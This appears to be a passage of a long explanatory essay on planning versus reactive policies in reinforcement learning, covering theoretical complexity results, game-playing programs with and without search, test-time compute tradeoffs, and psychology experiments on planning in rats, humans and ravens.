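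With H = 4, action 0 takes the state 0.10110 to 0.0110, and action 1 takes it to 0.0111. The extra 1 moves one place left at every step, so three steps later it reaches the front and earns a reward. If the fifth digit had already been a 1, adding another would have turned it into a 0. So the best policy takes action 1 when the digit in place H + 1 is a 0, and action 0 otherwise.

A graph of the next state against the current one needs at most three straight pieces for each action. A graph of the best action has 2^(H+1) pieces, because the binary digit in place H + 1 keeps flipping as the state rises from 0 to 1. That is 32 pieces for H = 4 and more than two million for H = 20. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. The neural networks they study compute functions made up of straight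 pieces, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many units to represent such a policy. A planner only needs to represent the rules for the next state, with their three or fewer pieces per action. Partial planning also helps, because looking k steps ahead before consulting stored values reduces the pieces those values need by a factor of 2^k, or 1,024 for ten steps.

The result depends heavily on how the state is encoded. If the network received the state's binary digits as separate inputs, it could read the digit in place H + 1, and the best reactive policy would be trivial.

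Dong and colleagues also checked whether such gaps arise without careful design. They generated 1,000 random environments whose rules had at most four pieces, and 8.6% of these had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one of these environments, a model-free Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden units did not find a near-optimal policy after a million episodes. Adding three steps of planning to a trained network brought its reward close to the best possible. Dong and colleagues conclude that the network could not represent what it needed. However, the optimal policy in this environment has only 765 pieces, which a network of that size could represent. The optimal values have about 40,000 pieces, so the network may have failed because it had to learn the values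 to get the policy.

The difference between values and policies also matters for a second result. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) measure a function's complexity by the size of the logic circuit that computes it. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, and must have a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. One example amounts to a row of lights in which each action flips two lights, and the agent gets a reward while all of them are off. A small circuit can compute the effect of an action and check whether all the lights are off. But a state has value only if the number of lights on is even, because flipping two lights never changes an odd number into an even one. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that circuits of this kind cannot compute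 whether the number of lights on is even.

Zhu and colleagues prove the same gap for a much broader class of environments. But in the lights example, a reactive policy doesn't need the values. It can follow the rule "flip any two lights that are on", which turns everything off as quickly as possible if the number is even. If the number is odd, no policy earns anything. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that the best policy can be simpler to represent than the values. In one of their environments, the agent works out the output of a logic circuit one gate at a time and gets a reward if the final gate gives 1. A small circuit can represent the best policy, but predicting the reward in advance requires solving the whole logic circuit.

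Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to imitate the rules, rewards and optimal values of five simulated robots. In every case, the errors were much larger for the values than for the rules or rewards. But Zhu and colleagues had to estimate those values with another learning algorithm, so the networks were partly imitating its mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that four steps of planning improved a simulated humanoid's performance considerably but did little for simpler robots. They also looked for a realistic task in which a sufficiently large network could not represent good values, and did not find one.

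A reactive policy can also have the advantage over a planner. Dong and colleagues note that the rules of an environment may be very complicated in ways that don't affect reward. For example, a reactive policy for a robot that carries parcels past a television can ignore the programme, while a planner that models everything in view would waste most of its capacity on predicting what the screen shows.

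### Learning from less experience

A planner should learn faster because each step in the world shows it a whole new state, which may consist of dozens of numbers, while a Q-learner gets one number to correct its estimate. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the difference can be exponential. The paper constructs a family of up to 2^H environments, each lasting H steps. A model-based learner finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of episodes that grows as a fixed power of H. If a model-free learner's number of episodes grows more slowly than 2^H, then in at least one of the environments it has at least a one in three chance of ending up with a policy that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward. For H = 30, 2^H is about a billion.

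The proof relies on a strict definition of "model-free", under which the learner has access to its surroundings only through the scores that a set of candidate value functions or policies give them. It cannot distinguish two situations with the same scores, even if they lead to different places. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of candidates can reveal the missing information and avoid the bound. A large neural network that learns from raw images can represent a vast range of value functions, so the bound may well not apply to it.

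Sun and colleagues also favor the model-based learner by assuming that its list of candidate models includes the true one, which is a stronger assumption than having the true value function on a list. They report that earlier work found almost no difference between the two approaches in environments small enough to represent in a table.

Researchers have compared the two approaches directly on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows a system 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and searches with it before every move. Its mean score was 194% and its median was 109%, far above the scores of model-free systems at the time.

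Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which does no search and takes the action with the highest stored value, yet averaged about 225%. Its median of about 92% was lower than EfficientZero's, so which system did better depends on how much a few very high scores should count. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which plans, then beat BBF on both measures, with an average of about 243% and a median of about 129%.

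People usually call BBF model-free, although its training isn't strictly so. Besides learning values from reward, the network learns to predict its own later internal features, using a component that plays no part in choosing actions. The network is also large and learns from each experience many times. BBF therefore shows that a system can learn quickly without planning when it acts, but it is much weaker evidence that learning to predict is unnecessary.

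### Spending more computation on harder cases

A network with a fixed number of layers and no internal loop does the same amount of work on every input, whether a chess position contains an obvious capture or a trap fifteen moves deep. A planner can stop early in the first case and keep searching in the second. Recurrent networks and language models partly avoid this limit because they run in loops. In a language model, the limit applies to each word but not to the whole response.

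It is harder to say exactly what a fixed number of layers rules out. Dong and colleagues proved a limit on networks with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of units, but only for their digit-shifting environment with a single number as input. They point out that a network with about H layers could represent the values by repeating a planner's calculation layer by layer, but they found such networks difficult to train even in a toy environment.

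The impossibility result for the row of lights is also proved, but it does not apply to neural networks. A unit in a network can add up many inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so a network can easily count lights. Feng and Zhong point out that networks with a fixed number of layers can therefore also represent the values in Zhu and colleagues' broader class of environments.

Feng and Zhong built an environment around the 3-SAT problem to get a limit that does apply to networks. The agent sees a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and has to satisfy every clause. It first chooses whether to give up, which earns 0.5. If it continues, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time and earns 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula, and nothing otherwise. A small circuit can represent these rules, because checking a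 finished assignment is easy. But the best first action depends on whether any assignment satisfies the formula, and determining that is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Feng and Zhong conclude that no network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of units can represent the best policy. Their conclusion depends on unproved conjectures, chiefly P ≠ NP, which says that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Their result about predicting a logic circuit's output depends on a separate conjecture, that networks with a fixed number of layers can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve quickly. They described that conjecture as unproved too.

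AI systems have recently settled several related questions, but P ≠ NP is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose to 96%. In early December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

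The 3-SAT environment is hard for planners as well. A planner that knows the rules can check any one assignment, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) time for the hardest formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI disproved this assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is still far from what computer scientists call fast, and if P ≠ NP, no planner can solve all such formulas quickly. But a planner can keep working on a hard formula for as long as someone is willing to wait, while the network has to answer after its last layer.

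### Planning machinery or accumulated knowledge

Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's post on direct and amortised optimisation, expects amortised systems to stay closer to their past behaviour than direct optimisers do and to improve more gradually, and therefore thinks they are probably safer. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser, such as a program that searches a tree of moves, can behave in ways that look nothing like its past behaviour. An amortised system's behaviour in new situations depends on how well its network generalises from the solutions in its training data. On this view, developers of a direct optimiser should worry mainly about its goal, while developers of an amortised system should also worry about its training data.

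The argument is most convincing for a system that learns from a fixed collection of examples. AlphaZero's network is also amortised, but it learned from its own improving searches, so its examples did not limit it to the level of any existing player. Millidge expects that advanced AI will combine the two approaches and rely mostly on amortisation, because it takes much less compute to run. Planning needs more compute when there are many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent can see only some of what matters.

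Millidge's distinction does not settle which of the two contributes more to general ability. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), argues that general intelligence is a specific mechanism that a system either has or lacks. The first part of this mechanism can build a mental model of any kind of situation, however unfamiliar. The second is a planning procedure that can use any such model without first practising.

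Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses. The person learns the rules and has an hour to think before playing a few games against an opponent that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. The game has 255,168 possible sequences of play, too many to go through mentally in an hour. According to Ruthenis, the person would look at the rules and quickly see, for instance, that the centre square is valuable, and only then imagine particular games. Animals, by contrast, learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time, as when they taste an unfamiliar fruit.

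A commenter disputes that any such threshold exists, arguing that computers have been able to represent any computable model for decades, and that programmers have combined such models with planning algorithms in many ways without matching the gains from other improvements. The commenter thinks ability comes instead from accumulated content, meaning concepts, rules of thumb and useful abstractions. On this view, animals can plan too, and humans do better because language and culture let them build up and share far more content. Ruthenis replies that if animals already had the necessary machinery, many more species should have developed a culture like that of early humans. The two agreed that argument alone would not settle the matter.

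Ruthenis also maintained in this exchange that language models only appear to communicate and that their output is all reflexes, which is much harder to believe now. Besides the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson describes an algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI model called 6.2 Astra, according to the researchers who published it. The algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and it runs in the least time possible, up to a constant factor. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades, so a stock of memorised responses could not have contained the solution. The commenter can still say that the model combined its enormous store of mathematical knowledge by ordinary means, and Ruthenis can say that using the knowledge in this way takes general planning machinery.

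In Dong and colleagues' environment, each extra step of planning halves what the agent has to store, which suggests that planning and stored knowledge can partly replace each other. It is very difficult to vary one and keep the other fixed in a person or a language model. This is easier in game-playing programs, because researchers can switch off the search and leave the trained network unchanged.

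## How much skill is lost when a network acts without searching?

The loss depends heavily on the task. In Go, one program's rating fell by more than 2,000 points when its search was switched off. The chess programs below lose several hundred points, and in many simpler games and control tasks the loss is small or zero.

### Go with the search switched off

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, DeepMind, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go in much the same way. After 40 days of training, the program played in a tournament against older programs, with five seconds for each move. Its network also competed alone, without searching, by playing whichever move it rated most probable. The full program reached a rating of 5,185, and the network alone 3,055.

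These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player is d points ahead, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a win rate of about 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts about 91%. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should beat the full program about once in 211,000 games. Nobody played that many games, so the figure depends on results against opponents rated in between. Over a smaller gap, the formula's prediction was close to the actual result. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89 in a match with longer time limits.

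The network alone was still a strong player. Its rating was 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 by searching on 176 graphics processors. Under the rating formula, the network would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

The experiment removed search from play but not from training. The network had learned from 29 million games in which search chose the moves, so its rating doesn't show how well a network would play if it had also trained without search.

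### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a searching chess engine's skill a network could learn. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and ran the engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. They collected 15.3 billion estimates, which a single copy of Stockfish would take about 24 years to produce. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights. To choose a move, the network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction, much as the Q-learner does with its table. Unlike the table, the network can do this for positions it has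 never seen.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data reached 2,711. With a gap of 412 points, the network should score about 8% against Stockfish. To explain why the network's rating was lower against programs, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of opponents may not share a common scale, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

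Some of the skill the network lacked depended on information missing from its inputs or training data. It sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would cause a draw by repeating an earlier position. The training data also gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it was three moves away or five. The network therefore didn't learn to prefer the faster win, and in a won position it could switch between plans until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the network's top five moves all had winning chances above 99%, so a search engine helped finish some games. A gap remained even with this fix. Larger networks did better, but making a network deeper without adding parameters stopped helping at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more scale would close the gap.

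The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind, with and without search:

| Program | Plays the most probable move | Plays the move with the best resulting position | Searches with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added between 440 and 693 points, depending on the program and on how the network chose moves without it. The middle column is a borderline case because the program uses the rules to find the position after each legal move, then evaluates it. This is planning one move deep, but researchers usually count it as playing without search. Leela's network played almost as well this way as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, so a better network can make up for the lack of search.

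Networks have improved further since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million parameters, trained on games in which Leela searched 600 positions for each move. The paper sets its rating scale so that the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues keeps its rating of 2,299. On this scale, the new network reached 2,374 by playing its most probable move. This takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, about one fifty-sixth of the older transformer's 427 billion. The new network reached 2,466 by evaluating the position after each legal move.

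The network does worse on longer combinations. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave it positions with a forced checkmate and had it play its most probable move each time. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. Once the network has found the first move of a mate in five, it faces a mate in four, which it solves 77.2% of the time. It solves 58.0% of mates in five overall, so it must find the first move about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. These estimates are rough because the positions differ at each depth, but they suggest that a single move is harder to find when the mate is further away.

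Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further on games it played against itself without search. This raised its accuracy on mates in four to about 81%, but its rating rose by 17 points at most. The network may find the right move in some of the positions it fails, since researchers have seen related networks compute a winning move in their middle layers and then discard it.

Training another copy only on puzzles raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, the highest in the study, but lowered its rating by about 258 points. It took only 22% of the points in 1,000 games against the original network. An assessor relying on puzzle accuracy would have picked the weakest player of the group as the best.

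Miłosz and colleagues also do not call any of these networks a "grandmaster", because nobody has tested them in games with the long time limits of serious human tournaments.

### Exchanging training for search

If extra training can replace search, it should be possible to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at different stages of training. On the largest board, Jones then varied how many positions the copies searched before each move, from one, which is just the network's immediate answer, to 512.

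For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the *test-time compute*, the computation it does when someone uses it. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, multiplying training compute by k divides the required test-time compute by about k^1.18. Doubling training compute therefore divides the compute needed for each move by about 2.3.

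Suppose a program took 10^15 operations to train and spends 1.5 billion on each move. Ten times as much training would cost another 9 × 10^15 operations, but the program could then play equally well with 100 million per move, a saving of 1.4 billion. The extra training would pay for itself after

9 × 10^15 / (1.4 × 10^9) ≈ 6.4 million moves

At 40 moves per game, that is about 160,000 games. Someone who wants to win one match should pay for more search, while a company with a million customers should pay for more training.

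Jones had expected compute to help much less at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices in every position that might come up. The rate of exchange applies to a small game in which the best programs already play perfectly, and it may differ in other games.

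Jones also found that a network's strength follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. A network tested only on the flat beginning of its curve would seem to gain nothing from search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted an equation to the lower part of one of Jones's curves and accurately predicted the rest, so in this case a tester could have estimated the effect of a large search from smaller ones.

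### Where planning helped and where it didn't

Board games suit search especially well because the program knows the rules exactly and a single mistake can lose the game. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied a wider range of tasks with MuZero, a program that searches much as AlphaZero does but learns its own model. The eight tasks were Go on a 9×9 board, Sokoban, three video games (including Pac-Man-style ones), and the control of three simulated bodies. The researchers removed search from different parts of the system and scaled the results so that an untrained network scored 0% and the full program scored 100%.

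| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both purposes in training, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| In training and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search during the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-part pendulum upright. A tester who watched the 90.3% version would see a network acting without search, but much of its skill would come from planning during training.

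More search in the final test sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score across the tasks tested was 4.7 percentage points below the normal program's. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned model may build up over long simulated sequences. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled at 625 simulations, although the simulator also gave the program information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

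An accurate model was not enough to make search helpful either. They tried a search that used the real simulator and examined every action instead of concentrating on those the network favoured. In Sokoban, it did much worse than the network without any search. They attribute this to poor value estimates for actions that the network rarely takes. An exhaustive search evaluates many of these actions and may choose one because of an error in its estimated value.

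In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" with eight controllable joints and a small humanoid with 20. Before each action, the planner simulated 250 ten-step sequences, using actions suggested by a reactive policy, and carried out the first action of the sequence it selected. The researchers compared this system with a carefully tuned model-free agent.

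On backward walking, planning helped the ant learn faster at first, but the model-free agent caught up. For the humanoid, planning made little difference at any stage. Planning helped much more when the robots had to move into one target pose after another, chosen from thousands. It made the humanoid learn faster and perform better in the end. Varied goals seem to favour planning because a new goal changes which actions are best but not how the body responds to them.

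The planner also depended on a trained policy here. Without one to suggest actions, a planner with the exact simulator scored about 13 on the humanoid's forward-walking task, where a good agent scores about 480. There are too many ways to move 20 joints for random suggestions to include many useful ones.

Byravan and colleagues also found that a robot could learn with the help of planning and then act without it. A reactive policy trained on a mixture of the planner's actions and reward could perform as well as the planner.

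### One score describes one budget

In the chess tournament, the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,299 and Leela's network, playing its most probable move, was rated 2,292, a difference well within the margin of error. When Leela's network guides 400 simulations, the resulting program is rated 2,858 and should score about 96% of the points against the transformer. An assessor who saw only the first two ratings would judge the networks equally capable and miss how much Leela's gains from search. The transformer had no search. Someone could build one around its predictions, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test this, so the tournament doesn't show how much it might gain.

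A curve that plots performance against the amount of computation a system may use therefore describes capability better than a single score does. Two systems can perform equally well with one amount of computation and very differently with others.

An assessor can still judge the system as a black box by treating the search budget as another input and testing the system at several settings.

Measuring the curve is harder than measuring a score, though. The assessor has to know that the system's budget is adjustable and be allowed to change it. A user with more money may also run the system at a budget the assessor couldn't afford to test, and the assessor would have to guess how well it performs there. Extending the curve worked well in Hex, but MuZero's performance sometimes fell as the search grew. Knowing whether a system searches with exact rules or an imperfect learned model would help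 an assessor predict which will happen, so knowing the mechanism is most useful for budgets that nobody has tested.

This problem is now routine with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers let users choose how much effort a model should spend. Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* gave several models the same drawing task at each setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 1,906 tokens (short pieces of text) at low effort and 12,638 at maximum effort, and the cost rose from about 10 cents to 63 cents. Writing more tokens isn't necessarily planning, but it does use more test-time compute, and an assessor can plot performance against that compute in the same way.

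The name of an effort setting does not reliably indicate how many tokens a model will use. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer tokens at high effort (3,454) than at medium (3,511). That was a single task, but it is a good reason for assessors to report the number of tokens used along with the setting.

Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in token use and cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra roughly equalled Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding tests while using one fifth of the tokens. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a broader index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol might not outscore GPT-6 Astra on an equal budget, because more spending may barely raise its score.

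Some developers now publish part of the necessary information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the score and time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks on a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in less time, so it is clearly ahead at these two points. But with only one point for each model, readers can't tell how either would do with ten minutes or ten hours.

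## Can behaviour alone tell a planner from a reactive policy?

Behaviour alone usually isn't enough to tell a planner from a reactive policy with certainty. Researchers can switch off a chess program's search, but they can't do this to a rat or a person, so psychologists have had to infer planning from behaviour. Their tests can rule out simple reactive policies, but critics have repeatedly found more elaborate ones that pass. Critics have also shown that a planner with a mistaken world model can look as if it isn't planning.

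### Learning without reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. The first group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. The second never found food and improved only slightly. The third found food for the first time on day 11, and by the next day these rats were making about as few errors as the first group. They had evidently learned the layout before they found any food, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

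A Q-learner would have done much worse. All its entries would have stayed at zero for the ten days without reward. The first meal would have changed only its entry for the last junction, the second meal would have reached the entry for the junction before that, and so on. It would have needed 14 rewarded runs before its first turn improved.

The rats must therefore have had something like a world model, but they may not have planned at each junction. Nearly a day passed between runs, long enough for an agent like Dyna to replay the maze with the new reward and update its stored values.

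Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a well-known revaluation test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. The first group learned to dislike the earned food and, when returned to the lever, pressed it less than the second group did, although pressing had never made them ill. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not learn to stop by pressing and tasting the food again.

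Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version of the test that uses two levers and two foods to check that illness hasn't just made the rats less willing to press anything. They also note that, under the right conditions, animals with enough training keep working for a food they no longer want. Researchers have interpreted this as a shift from planning to model-free habit. If they are right, the same animal can pass the test early in training and fail it later.

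### The two-step task

Devaluation happens only once, so it yields little data. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that poses a similar challenge on every trial.

A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one. These *common transitions* happen 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, a *rare transition* leads to the opposite screen. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

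Rewards that follow a rare transition are especially informative. Suppose a participant values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of blue rises to 0.75. A planner then values the two symbols like this:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B because B is the better way to get back to blue. A model-free learner that credits the reward to its first choice raises the value of A to 0.75 and chooses A again.

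| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat its choice | Tends to repeat its choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat its choice | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat its choice |

Seventeen people did about 200 trials each, and as a group they showed both the model-free effect of reward and the planner's pattern. The first was clear in 14 people and the second in 10, and both were clear in seven. Daw and colleagues then fitted a weighted mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, with median weights of 61% for the model-free learner and 39% for the planner.

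The experiment also included brain scans, which did not separate the two systems either. Activity in the ventral striatum, which tracks errors in predicting reward, reflected both model-free values and the planner's values, although many researchers had thought the region belonged to a separate model-free system. This activity reflected the planner's values more in people whose choices showed more planning.

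### Habits that look like planning

Planning brings almost no benefit in the original two-step task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner won 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Animals often give up on a difficult strategy that gains them so little, so researchers adapting the task for animals need to make the better option more obvious.

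Akam and colleagues tried a simplified version. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each screen has only one symbol. One screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

In this version, though, the model-free learner also produced the planner's pattern of repeating and switching. Suppose pink is currently the better screen. A learner that correctly chooses A gets a rare transition followed by a reward on 20% × 20% = 4% of trials, while one that wrongly chooses B gets this combination on 20% × 80% = 16% of trials. A reward after a rare transition is therefore a sign that the choice was wrong. A learner is more likely to choose wrongly when it has no strong preference, and it is then also more likely to switch on the next trial, even if it ignores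 transitions. Adding the correctness of each choice to the statistical analysis solves this problem.

That correction doesn't help with another agent, which follows four fixed rules:

- After a reward on pink, choose A.
- After a reward on blue, choose B.
- After no reward on pink, choose B.
- After no reward on blue, choose A.

Akam and colleagues call this the "reward-as-cue" agent. It can learn the rules model-free by treating the result of the previous trial as part of its current situation. If it chooses A, lands on blue and wins, it chooses B next, as the planner would, but without predicting where B leads. A careful analyst can still tell it from a planner, because its choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values reflect many earlier trials.

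Their "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is better and has a fixed response to each possibility. If it starts undecided, one reward on pink raises its confidence in pink to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94% (ignoring the small chance that the screens have just swapped). Earlier trials therefore affect its choices much as they affect a planner's, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues accept that its estimate is a form of world model, but the agent doesn't predict where an action will lead.

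Akam and colleagues could tell the latent-state agent from the planner by comparing how well each fitted a set of choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials per agent, and people in these experiments usually do about 200. They doubt that habits like the latent-state agent's explain most of the human results, since participants had little time to learn them and had been told how the task worked. They worry more about animals, which often train for much longer.

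One solution is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. The rule "after a reward on pink, choose A" stops working when A no longer leads mostly to pink, while a planner only has to update its model. The reversals make the habit harder to learn, but an agent could still manage without planning if it tracked four situations instead of two, one for each combination of which screen is better and which way the transitions run, and learned a response to each.

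### Planners that look model-free

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that the opposite mistake is also common, because many people who seem to mix planning with model-free learning are actually planning with the wrong model of the task.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* grew out of a study of habits that unexpectedly found effects of reward that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. The researchers concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one version people travelled by magic carpet, and in another by spaceship.

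On a poster, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) report median weights on planning of 0.76 for the carpet version and 0.79 for the spaceship version, with 45 participants in all. The median in Daw and colleagues' original experiment was 0.39, even though the probabilities were the same.

They also simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the task. One learned much more after common transitions than after rare ones, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose it values both screens at 0.5 and chooses A. Since A leads to pink 70% of the time and B 30%, A's advantage over B is 0.4 × (value of pink − value of blue). After one trial, this comes to:

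| What happened | Updated value | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Pink: 0.9 | +0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | Pink: 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, reward | Blue: 0.6 | −0.04 |
| Rare transition, no reward | Blue: 0.4 | +0.04 |

Averaged over the two kinds of transition, A is ahead by 0.06 after a reward and behind by 0.06 after no reward. In the usual analysis, this counts as a sign of model-free learning, even though the agent plans on every trial.

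The new instructions may not remove all model-free behaviour, though. Other researchers later gave the carpet story to 59 people and again found a mixture of planning and model-free behaviour, even when they left out those who had misunderstood the task.

People may also know more than their choices reveal. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that people's mouse movements could show knowledge of a task's structure that their choices did not.

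### Do ravens plan?

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested ravens on tasks unrelated to hiding food, because the birds may have a special instinct for hiding it. The ravens learned to get a treat from a box by putting a stone into it, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later they had to choose one of several objects before they could use it. They mostly chose the stone or the bottle cap, even when that meant giving up a small treat. In some tests they had to wait 17 hours to use the object. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan.

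Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, modelled this experiment and an earlier one on apes with a program that cannot simulate future events. The program learns a value for each response to an object and a value for the object itself. An object gains value when it leads to something valuable, much as the doorway before the junction did in Q-learning.

Lind set the large reward at 6, the small treat at 2 and the learning rate at 0.2. If we ignore a small penalty for each action, the first success raises the value of the box from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the simulated raven takes the stone to the box, the value of the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough practice, the stone's value approaches 6, so the raven prefers it to a treat worth 2 without having to picture the box or the food inside.

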